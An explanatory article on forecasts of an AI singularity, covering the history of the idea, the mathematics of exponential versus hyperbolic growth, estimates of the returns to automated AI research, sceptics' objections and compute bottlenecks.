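# Forecasts of an AI singularity: how to test them, what limits sceptics cite, and how defence planners should weigh them

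## What a singularity forecast claims

A singularity forecast is a prediction that artificial intelligence (AI) will surpass human intelligence and then improve itself at an accelerating rate, until ordinary prediction fails. The idea is about sixty years old, and for most of that time it was discussed mainly by mathematicians, futurists and science-fiction writers, but business leaders have now taken it up. In August 2026 Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, wrote to their investors that "as of January 1st, the world had entered the singularity", though they conceded that the term is "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Kahn (2026) reports in *Welcome to the singularity* that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have said much the same, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October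 that the singularity had begun this year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was only in its "foothills".

The term "singularity" is vague, which matters to anyone who has to act on a forecast of one, especially a defence planner. It covers several predictions that could come true years apart, or never, so the first step is to separate them.

### Where the idea came from

The feedback argument goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever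 needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Good's argument does not fully support the word "unquestionably". He was answering people like B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when it was easier to make human brains the usual way. Good guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary intellect, it was fairly likely that they could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. His argument gives a reason to expect a chain of better machines, but no reason to expect each to arrive sooner than the one before. If every design is harder than the last, the chain could just as well slow down.

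The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge brought the word "singularity" into general use. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) credited John von Neumann with an earlier use of the word for accelerating technology in general, but reserved it for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought this intelligence might come from computers, networks, brain-computer interfaces or biology. Good had thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the twentieth century. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described what failure would look like. Hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work, leaving very powerful machines but no runaway growth in intelligence.

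Ray Kurzweil, the futurist whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* popularised the idea, supplied the best-known dates. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he stood by his 1999 prediction of human-level AI by 2029 and his forecast of a singularity in 2045, by which he means people joining their brains to computers in the cloud. The 2029 date comes from a single graph of how much computation a constant dollar buys, which Kurzweil traces back to 1939. He estimated that matching a human takes about a trillion calculations per second and read off the year the line would reach that level. The line is straight on a logarithmic scale, so the growth rate is steady rather than increasing, and his figures imply a doubling roughly every eighteen months for eight decades.

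### The terms

In the loose sense, a singularity is a period in which AI surpasses humans and then advances too fast for ordinary prediction. In the mathematical sense, it is a quantity reaching infinity at a finite date, a definition that *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) favours as less ambiguous. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field believes the infinity will arrive; they expect the formula to stop matching reality before then. Even Kurzweil, whom Ord quotes, found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

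Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build better successors, which in turn help more. Ord applies the term even where humans still do almost all the work, and even where the gains quickly fizzle out. It is therefore much weaker than an intelligence explosion, which is a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress that occurs because better AI does better AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes years of advances squeezed into months or less, in contrast to the "rapid but largely steady progress" of recent years. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. A software intelligence explosion would come from better algorithms alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. Its feedback loop could be quick because improved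 software can be used for further research almost at once, whereas better chips have to be manufactured first.

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Compute is the computing power developers need to train models, run them and test research ideas. A timeline is a forecast of when a stated milestone will arrive, and takeoff is the course and speed of progress after AI can do most AI research. A forecaster can consistently expect a short timeline and a slow takeoff, or a long timeline and a fast takeoff.

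### Exponential growth and accelerating growth

Suppose some measure of AI ability takes two years to double. If it grows linearly, it adds the same amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If it grows exponentially, every doubling takes two years. If it grows hyperbolically, each doubling takes less time than the one before, for example half as long.

| | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
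|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| Second doubling | 4 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| Third doubling | 8 years | 2 years | 6 months |
| Fourth doubling | 16 years | 2 years | 3 months |
| Ten doublings in all | 2,046 years | 20 years | just under 4 years |

The hyperbolic column follows a toy model that Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In this model, AI researchers run on computer chips and also design them, so each doubling of chip speed doubles the researchers' own speed and halves the wait for the next doubling. The tenth doubling finishes about a day and a half before the end of year four. Infinitely many more doublings fit into the remaining time, and at year four the formula gives infinity. The exponential column stays finite however long it runs.

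People confuse exponential with hyperbolic growth because "exponential" means "faster and faster" in everyday speech. Vinge wrote of "an exponential runaway" while describing progress on ever shorter time scales, which is hyperbolic growth. An exponential curve does get steeper on ordinary graph paper, because each year adds more than the last, but its percentage growth and doubling time stay the same. Kurzweil's graph shows eighty years of exponential growth in computing without a singularity. An ability that doubles every seven months grows about 380-fold in five years, enough to upset most plans, even though its percentage growth rate never rises.

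A falling doubling time is real acceleration, but it does not establish hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity on a finite date. Ord points out that a measure that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on for ever would outrun every exponential but never reach infinity on any date. For growth to be hyperbolic, the time between one AI system and its improved successor would have to shrink quickly towards zero. Ord thinks this very unlikely, since each way of improving AI seems to need some minimum time. He finds it more plausible that there would be steady growth at the pace of human research, then acceleration while AI takes over the work, then steady growth at machine pace, and finally a plateau. Someone measuring during the acceleration could easily fit a curve to the data that reaches infinity, and would be wrong.

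Whether progress looks exponential also depends on how it is measured, so a forecast of exponential progress means little unless the forecaster names the measure. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale. Because Elo is logarithmic, the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before it makes a mistake, which becomes infinite when the system reaches 100% reliability at a given set of tasks. That would be impressive, but the system would still be unable to do anything outside the set.

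### Four claims in one forecast

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the outlook common among people who work on AI safety into predictions of imminent recursive self-improvement, imminent superintelligence and imminent transformation of the world. He observes that each prediction combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. Williams is himself a sceptic, and he holds that the best sceptical arguments count only against the speed and scale. At most, they show that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence patchier and social change more gradual than believers expect. They do not refute the direction, which he thinks is hugely important. He is right that disproving a predicted date does not disprove the trend behind it. But a forecast of direction alone is very safe, because it sets no date by which it could be proved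 wrong. Planners also need to know the speed and scale, which remain in dispute.

Williams's claim about self-improvement still contains two predictions, that AI will do the research and that progress will then speed up. Separating them gives four claims to test in all.

The automation question is when AI will be able to do AI research. Forecasters often use the milestone of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which is roughly an AI good enough that a company would choose it alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. The relevant evidence is which research tasks AI completes, how long and open-ended they are, and how much human help it needs. Coding is only part of AI research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, but completed 26% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision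 in August.

Progress may or may not accelerate once AI research is fully automated. Automated researchers add labour, but good ideas may get harder to find. Economists measure this balance with the returns to research, r, which is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, progress speeds up; if it is exactly 1, the pace holds steady; and if it is below 1, progress slows. Full automation could therefore arrive on schedule and, if r is below 1, produce only a temporary burst of progress.

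Another part of a forecast is the ceiling, or how far AI gets before it levels off. Ord complains that people tend to assume an explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence, and so picture something close to omniscience. The explosion might stall far lower, at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. Chan and colleagues allow that progress might also be uneven, with AI becoming superhuman in fields such as mathematics and cyber operations long before it does so in general.

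Impact is the question of how soon the world outside the laboratory changes. Chan and colleagues concede that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. The delay will differ between fields. In their example, AI speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself while people have to manufacture and inject a vaccine. Impact can also come before the other three. Even without an explosion, Kahn reports a 20% jump in one-person firms in the United States since 2025, which the Nasdaq Economic Institute attributes to AI tools.

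### Evidence for the wrong claim

The most common error in this debate is to treat evidence for one of these claims as if it settled another. The Collisons' letter is an example. According to Kahn, Stripe saw sign-ups rise 50% in a year, and its newest customers were earning more than the previous year's had at the same stage. These are facts about impact. They are not evidence that AI progress is feeding on itself, because they would fit equally well with AI that had stopped improving and was only spreading.

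In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers on more than 370 open problems in mathematics, which shows how capable AI can be in one field but not whether it can do AI research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose case Smith (2026) summarises in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, argues that it soon will, because AI research, like mathematics, rewards persistence and produces results that researchers can check. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, denies that the skill carries over. He argues that the recent gains come from training on tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, whereas research also requires judgement about which hypotheses to try and when to give up. He cites an experiment in which AI agents tackled the questions behind unpublished conference papers and the human researchers graded the results.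 The agents managed the engineering but persisted with approaches that had plainly failed. This is direct evidence against the claim that AI can already automate all of AI research, but it does not indicate how fast progress would be once a later system could.

Sceptics make the opposite mistake. Smith lists the arguments that the writer Ramez Naam made in September 2026, including that AI could automate only short pieces of research, that research has diminishing returns, and that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up. The first argument is about automation and the second is about acceleration. The third is weak evidence about either, because the theory predicts a large speed-up only after AI has taken over most of the work. It was also soon out of date, because in November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that Anthropic's progress had accelerated and guessed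 that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. People who expect a singularity can also read too much into this report, because AI that speeds up research once, by a fixed factor, does not by itself start a loop that keeps accelerating.

### What to ask a forecaster

AI timelines can refer to different milestones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several: an AI system with a particular ability, an effect in the physical world, the end of human involvement in AI research, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Two forecasters who both say 2028 may mean different milestones, which could occur a decade apart. Mowshowitz expects an SAR to lead quickly to AI that could automate all white-collar work, and giving both milestones the same date assumes this acceleration.

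A singularity forecast should give a date and show how much that date moves when the inputs change slightly. According to Williams, the length of software task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. If a milestone is ten doublings away, it is nearly six years off with a seven-month doubling time and a little over three years off with a four-month one.

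A forecast that gives only a year leaves its probability unclear. The year could be the forecaster's best guess, the point at which the chance is even, or the earliest date worth worrying about, and a planner would treat each of those differently. Vinge said only that he would be surprised by a date outside 2005 to 2030. Mowshowitz is more exact and puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under.

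Singularity forecasts also depend on conditions. Kurzweil's dates assume that computing keeps getting cheaper at its historical rate. Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion assume that researchers can keep finding better algorithms without many more chips. Mowshowitz notes that timelines lengthen if companies or governments decide to slow development, so a forecast that leaves out policy implicitly assumes that nobody will intervene.

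## Test whether self-improvement would speed up or fade

Automated AI research speeds up if the returns to research, r, are above 1 and fades if they are below 1. Economists derive this condition from an equation in which more research effort speeds progress but new ideas become harder to find, and much of the recent work on intelligence explosions relies on it.

### The feedback equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. Applied to AI, it is:

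progress = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, which modellers usually define as the amount of work it does per unit of compute. E is research effort, and progress is how much A rises each month, ignoring a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to extra effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. If λ is lower, progress less than doubles because some of the new researchers duplicate others' work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

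Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β

If people do all the research and their number stays the same, A rises but E does not, so growth slows. A company therefore has to keep hiring researchers to keep growth steady.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Replacing E with A gives:

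growth rate = constant × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate therefore rises as the software improves only if λ is greater than β. Since r is λ divided by β, the threshold for acceleration is r = 1.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) works through an example using Chan and colleagues' central estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which make r about 1.39. Each time the software doubles in quality, ideas become about twice as hard to find, which alone would halve the growth rate. The AI workforce also doubles, which alone would multiply the growth rate by 2.64. Together the two effects multiply it by 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

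### Three paths from the same start

If software quality is doubling every 4.5 months when AI takes over the research, Chan and colleagues calculate that nine doublings, each 76% as long as the last, would take about 17 months. The software would then be 512 times better and improving more than ten times as fast as at the start. Li and colleagues treat growth as continuous, and their formula reaches infinity after 16.65 months. That figure treats 4.5 months as the doubling time implied by the initial growth rate. If 4.5 months is instead the actual length of the first doubling, the formula reaches infinity after 19 months.

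If r is instead 0.7, with the same β, every tenfold gain in software quality roughly halves the growth rate. The table compares these two cases with the borderline one, all starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until software is 10 times better | 22 months | 15 months | 10 months |
| Time until it is 100 times better | 65 months | 30 months | 14 months |
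| Time until it is 1,000 times better | 152 months | 45 months | 15.5 months |
| Doubling time at that point | 3 years | 4.5 months | 9 days |

Software keeps improving even when the loop fades. With r at 0.7, it still becomes a thousand times better in under thirteen years. The three paths are also hard to tell apart early on. After six months, the software would be 2.3, 2.5 or 3.1 times better than at the start, and rough measurements could easily obscure the difference.

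The 16.65-month estimate is sensitive to λ. Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40 means that doubling research effort more than doubles progress, whereas Ord describes λ as at most 1, because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. Whether growth accelerates depends only on r, the ratio of λ to β, but the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between them. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping r at 1.39 would lower β to 0.72 and lengthen the time to infinity to about 23 months.

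The value of r is very uncertain. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate with a 90% interval from 0.727 to 2.094. Li and colleagues fit an illustrative probability distribution to that interval and get a 74% chance that r is above 1. If r is above 1, the median time to reach infinity is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of taking more than five years and a 7% chance of taking more than ten. The long waits come from values of r only slightly above 1, where progress accelerates very slowly.

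Luck also matters if progress comes in large steps. Li and colleagues let improvements arrive at random times. If each improves the software by 1%, the luck averages out, and the date falls between 15.5 and 17.9 months in 90% of cases. If each doubles the software's quality, the range widens to between 9.7 and 31.9 months, even with r known exactly. Li and colleagues present all these figures as illustrations of the mathematics, not forecasts.

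### Where the formula stops working

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to two thousand years of world population. The curve matched the past well, but it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has now passed without this happening, because population growth had slowed decades earlier.

Chan and colleagues treat infinity in their model the same way, as the point where the model breaks down. They accept that physical limits must eventually push r below 1, so the practical question is how far software improves before then. If r stays above 1 for only two or three doublings, the gain is about what a good year of progress would bring, but if it stays there for ten, software becomes about a thousand times better in less than a year and a half.

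Delays also remove the infinity, well before any physical limit would. An improvement helps with research only after a company has trained and deployed a system that uses it. Li and colleagues therefore make today's research effort depend on the software of a few months ago, while the difficulty of finding new ideas still depends on today's software. With a fixed delay of any length, the formula never reaches infinity, however high r is. In each period as long as the delay, the AI researchers run only on software that existed when the period began, so they can make only a finite amount of progress.

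Growth is still very fast even with the delay. With a three-month delay and r at 1.39, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that was 100 times better than at the start would be 10,000 times better 6.4 months later, and 100 million times better 6.4 months after that. The delay therefore rules out a singularity in the mathematical sense, but not an intelligence explosion. The result also assumes that every improvement is delayed, so it does not cover a loop in which some improvements take effect instantly.

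Ord generalises the point by treating self-improvement as a series of rounds. The time that one round takes is its generation time. He proves that AI ability reaches infinity on a finite date only if two conditions both hold:

- **The Zeno condition.** Generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. Rounds that each take half as long as the last qualify, as in Solomonoff's toy model. Rounds of 1 month, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not, because their total grows for ever.
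- **The boundlessness condition.** The gains must add up to an unlimited total. They need not get bigger, and they can even shrink from round to round, as long as the total has no ceiling.

Both conditions must hold. An AI system could improve by a vastly larger factor in each round and still never reach infinity if the rounds did not shorten fast enough. This contradicts the usual picture of an explosion, in which the size of each improvement drives the process.

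The loops Ord considers differ widely in length. He estimates that designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, improving how a model is trained takes months, and changing the software around a model takes seconds. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements unless the slower ones keep progressing. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, which would be more informative than another estimate of the singularity's date.

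An r above 1 today would also be weaker evidence of an explosion than it seems, because the equation assumes that λ and β never change. Ord points out that without such an assumption, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because returns could rise or fall later. The danger also does not depend on r. If AI made research ten times faster and then caused no further acceleration, a decade's progress would still arrive every year.

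### How strong the loop is

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, thinks the standard equation leaves out something important because it counts research effort as a single quantity. The equation therefore implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and that enough copies of a mediocre AI could replace a brilliant one.

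Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of improvement. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform. In his model, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI needs less compute for its own tasks, but the tasks that only people can do still limit progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so the same amount of AI labour is divided among more of them.

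He calculates a separate return for each, and both have to be above 1. The return for efficiency is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research input, which he measures by staff numbers at leading AI companies. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold. The ratio of their logarithmic growth rates is 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Each doubling of cumulative research effort has therefore produced slightly more than one doubling of efficiency, which is barely enough to keep the loop going.

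Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses the length of tasks that AI completes half the time, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023 on METR's tests. He attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that only people could still do. This gives a capability return of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate assumes that long research tasks differ from short ones mainly in length, but choosing a research direction, for example, may be hard for other reasons.

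Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from its plausible range. In 49% of them, both returns were above 1, producing an explosion. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. The reverse happened in 7%, and both fell short in the remaining 7%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations, which is a more robust finding.

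Uncertainty about the efficiency figure accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. Tadepalli pools four estimates of how fast AI software becomes more efficient. Dividing each by the same staff growth shows how much the result depends on which estimate is used.

| Evidence on efficiency | Growth per year (log scale) | Implied efficiency returns |
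|---|---|---|
| Falling price of running open models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Compute needed to train language models to a fixed standard, 2012–2023 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed standard in image recognition | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| The part of past gains that did not depend on scale | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The last row comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of it was independent of the scale of training. A software intelligence explosion would, by definition, take place on a fixed stock of chips. If past software gains were large partly because companies kept building bigger models, the historical rate overstates what researchers could achieve once the hardware stopped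 growing. The first row measures what matters for such an explosion, the cost of running AI researchers, but it covers only a few open models between April 2024 and November 2025.

Other estimates of r also lie close to 1. Tadepalli lists an estimate of 0.83 from computer chess, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and one of 1.2 from computer vision, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill got 1.26 from computer vision and 1.89 from language models. Their range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1, but their range for computer vision, 0.73 to 2.09, includes values below 1. After rounding, the computer vision range matches the interval that Chan and colleagues cite. The uncertainty in the worked example therefore probably comes from the history of image recognition, which may be a poor guide to automated research on language models.

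### Why Naam's estimate is so much lower

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that, on the best current data, the self-improvement loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself". On a scale where 1 is self-sustaining, he puts its strength between 0.1 and 0.2, far below Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07 for efficiency.

This figure is part of Naam's broader argument. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and is superhuman in some narrow fields. But he argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that impressive statistics about AI's contribution correspond to much smaller gains in progress, and that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources. He also suggests that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

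The feedback equation supports that last suggestion. Steady growth requires research effort to keep rising, and AI companies cannot go on more than doubling their staff every year. As hiring slows, AI will have to make up the shortfall in research effort before it can speed up progress. But this weakens another of Naam's arguments, that AI progress shows no sign of speeding up, because a steady pace could hide a large and growing contribution from AI. METR's November report of faster progress at Anthropic, which Salvaggio describes, has also made that observation out of date.

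Much of the gap between Naam and Tadepalli comes from how they measure the loop. Naam uses a model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper by nine economists. It divides the loop into separate links, such as the effect of a more capable model on the speed of algorithmic progress, and combines their strengths. If one link is weak in current data, the whole loop comes out weak. Tadepalli infers the returns from how fast software improved as companies hired more people, without directly measuring how a more capable model affects algorithmic progress. He assumes that automated researchers would produce the same returns.

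Naam and Tadepalli also consider different stages of automation. Naam's data come from a period in which people still direct most AI research, although he applies his conclusion to fully autonomous self-improvement. Tadepalli's condition describes the loop's behaviour as the share of tasks that only people can do approaches zero. A loop could be several times too weak to sustain itself today but become self-sustaining later if automating the remaining tasks released gains that human work had been holding back. In that case, Naam's low figure would be right for the present, but his conclusion about autonomous self-improvement would be wrong. His figure is the better guide if the remaining tasks are much harder to automate than the earlier ones.

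The inputs behind the figure of 5 to 10 are weak. Two METR researchers who co-wrote the paper called its calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft" in a July note published by METR (2026). They know least about the link from better models to faster algorithmic progress. They list several reasons why an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data and AI skills too specialised to help with the whole of research, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They conclude that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration, which Naam, who used the paper's model, considers unlikely.

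Tadepalli's estimate has problems of its own. He concedes that his growth rates come from different periods and that estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten. Replacing the pooled efficiency rate with the part that does not depend on scale, using his own table of evidence and the same model, can produce a figure as low as Naam's. He also leaves out the possibility that AI will become much better than people at choosing research directions, which could make the loop stronger than any historical figure suggests.

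The estimates therefore do not justify planning for only one outcome. They do show that the most useful measurement would be how fast the cost of running AI at a fixed standard falls at the leading companies, on their latest models. The disagreement is also narrower than it appears, because Naam still expects "incredibly rapid AI progress by the standards of nearly any other technology". Lambert (2026) takes a similar position in *Lossy self-improvement*. He expects AI to bring at least a year of rapid progress at the cutting edge, and argues that self-improvement is real but will not lead to a fast takeoff.

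### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argued against an intelligence explosion on more general grounds. He mainly criticised two philosophers who had developed Good's argument. One of them, David Chalmers, had spelled out a premise the argument needs in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). This premise, which he called the proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

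Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), described the speed of improvement as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. If AI supplies all the effort and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Growth faster than exponential requires recalcitrance to fall.

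Thorstad replied that neither of them had given enough reason to expect rapid growth to last. Three of his objections directly concern the feedback loop.

**Ideas get harder to find.** Thorstad drew on work by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, who found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. AI research shows the same pattern. Tadepalli cites removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data. Both discoveries brought large gains, but each can be made only once.

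The objection holds against Chalmers's premise, because a more intelligent designer may face a harder design problem. But it does not show that the loop would fade. The feedback equation already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, through β, and progress still accelerates if effort grows fast enough. Chip research became much harder over roughly four decades, yet chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of density, which corresponds to an r of about 5.

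*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that automation can offset diminishing returns through two loops: advances in one field of research help others, and higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to a growth singularity within six years. This shows that growth can explode even if new ideas get harder to find. Neither the simulation nor the estimates of r for software alone establish whether the combined loops are strong enough in reality.

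**Intelligence grows more slowly than hardware.** Thorstad pointed to games such as chess, in which exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in playing strength. If intelligence behaves the same way, even an explosion in computing efficiency would increase intelligence only modestly.

Part of this is an effect of the scale, since chess ratings are logarithmic. Ord shows that taking the logarithm of a measure does not change whether it reaches infinity on a finite date, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. But the objection still stands, because the outcome depends on which quantity feeds back into research. If research effort depended only on intelligence, and intelligence rose with the logarithm of software efficiency, effort would grow so slowly that the loop would fade for any β above zero.

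Those who expect an explosion avoid this result by relying on the number of automated researchers. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that soon after AI can fully automate AI research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. More efficient software adds to that number even if no individual copy becomes more intelligent. Ord accepts the mechanism but calls it a "labour explosion" and notes that it is not a model of rising intelligence.

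The objection depends on whether a huge number of competent researchers can replace a few exceptional ones. Tadepalli's example of Radford and the students suggests that they cannot do so completely. Having more researchers should help a great deal with research that consists of many separate experiments, but may help very little with choosing which experiments are worth running. Thorstad's point therefore weakens predictions of godlike intelligence more than predictions that AI research will accelerate.

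**Bottlenecks.** If AI speeds up most of research a thousandfold but people still have to do one essential part, that part will take up nearly all the time and limit how fast research can go. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but agrees that current models lack basic abilities to learn and that this makes them less productive at work.

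Calculations by Li and colleagues suggest that a bottleneck that always takes up the same share of research effort would only delay explosive growth, while one that grows with AI ability could prevent it. They consider what happens if companies divert some of the automated workforce to other work, such as safety. In their central case, diverting a constant half of it would delay the explosion from about 17 months to about 44. To reduce explosive growth to ordinary exponential growth, the diverted share would have to keep rising, to 47% when the software was ten times better and 85% when it was a thousand times better.

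The bottleneck created by tasks that only people can do should loosen as AI improves. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Tadepalli's estimates suggest that automation probably does advance fast enough, since capability returns were above 1 in 85% of his simulations. This is the best available answer to Thorstad on this point, but it depends on the remaining tasks being as easy to automate as the earlier ones.

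It does not answer the objection if something other than research labour limits progress. New ideas need testing, which takes compute and time. Forethought replies that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so companies might keep speeding them up along with everything else. Tadepalli's simulations cannot test that reply because his model leaves out the compute that experiments use.

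## Check whether a shortage of computing power would stop it

The main technical objection to a software intelligence explosion is that automated researchers would not have enough chips to test their ideas. Researchers can rarely tell from theory whether a new algorithm works, so they usually have to train a model with it. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers or more, whereas such companies now employ thousands. With no new chips, those millions would have to share the machines that thousands share now, and most of them might have to wait to run their experiments.

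How much a shortage of computing power matters depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. Researchers who are short of chips can design their tests more carefully, try ideas on smaller models and stop unpromising runs early. Economists call the ease of such replacement the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma).

### What more researchers can do with the same chips

The feedback equation treats research effort as a single quantity. To study the shortage of chips, economists split it into compute for experiments, K, and research labour, L, and combine the two with a constant-elasticity formula:

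research effort = [γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The weight γ (gamma) measures how important compute is relative to labour, on a scale from 0 to 1. If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, so plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, so a shortage of either holds research back. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

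Suppose the weights are equal, chips (K) and labour (L) both start at 1, and labour then rises to 100 while chips stay at 1. With σ at 0.5, ρ is −1 and research effort rises to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/100), or 1.98, so a hundred times as many researchers don't quite double it. With σ at 1, effort rises to the square root of 100, which is 10. With σ at 2, it rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30.

| Elasticity (σ) | Effort with 100 times the labour | With a million times | With unlimited labour |
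|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | no ceiling |

The elasticity also changes the test for acceleration. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out the conditions for acceleration if AI can fully replace human researchers and the stock of chips is fixed. If σ is above 1, the returns to research, r, only have to exceed 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, r must first be multiplied by labour's weight. With equal weights, the estimate of 1.39 used earlier falls to about 0.7, so progress fades instead of accelerating. If σ is below 1, progress can accelerate without limit only if ideas get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

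In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) apply the middle case to their own estimates of r. They estimate that leading AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute and use that share as compute's weight, which leaves a third of r. Their estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and their estimate for computer vision falls from 1.26 to 0.42. The top of their range for language models, 3.21, falls to just above 1.

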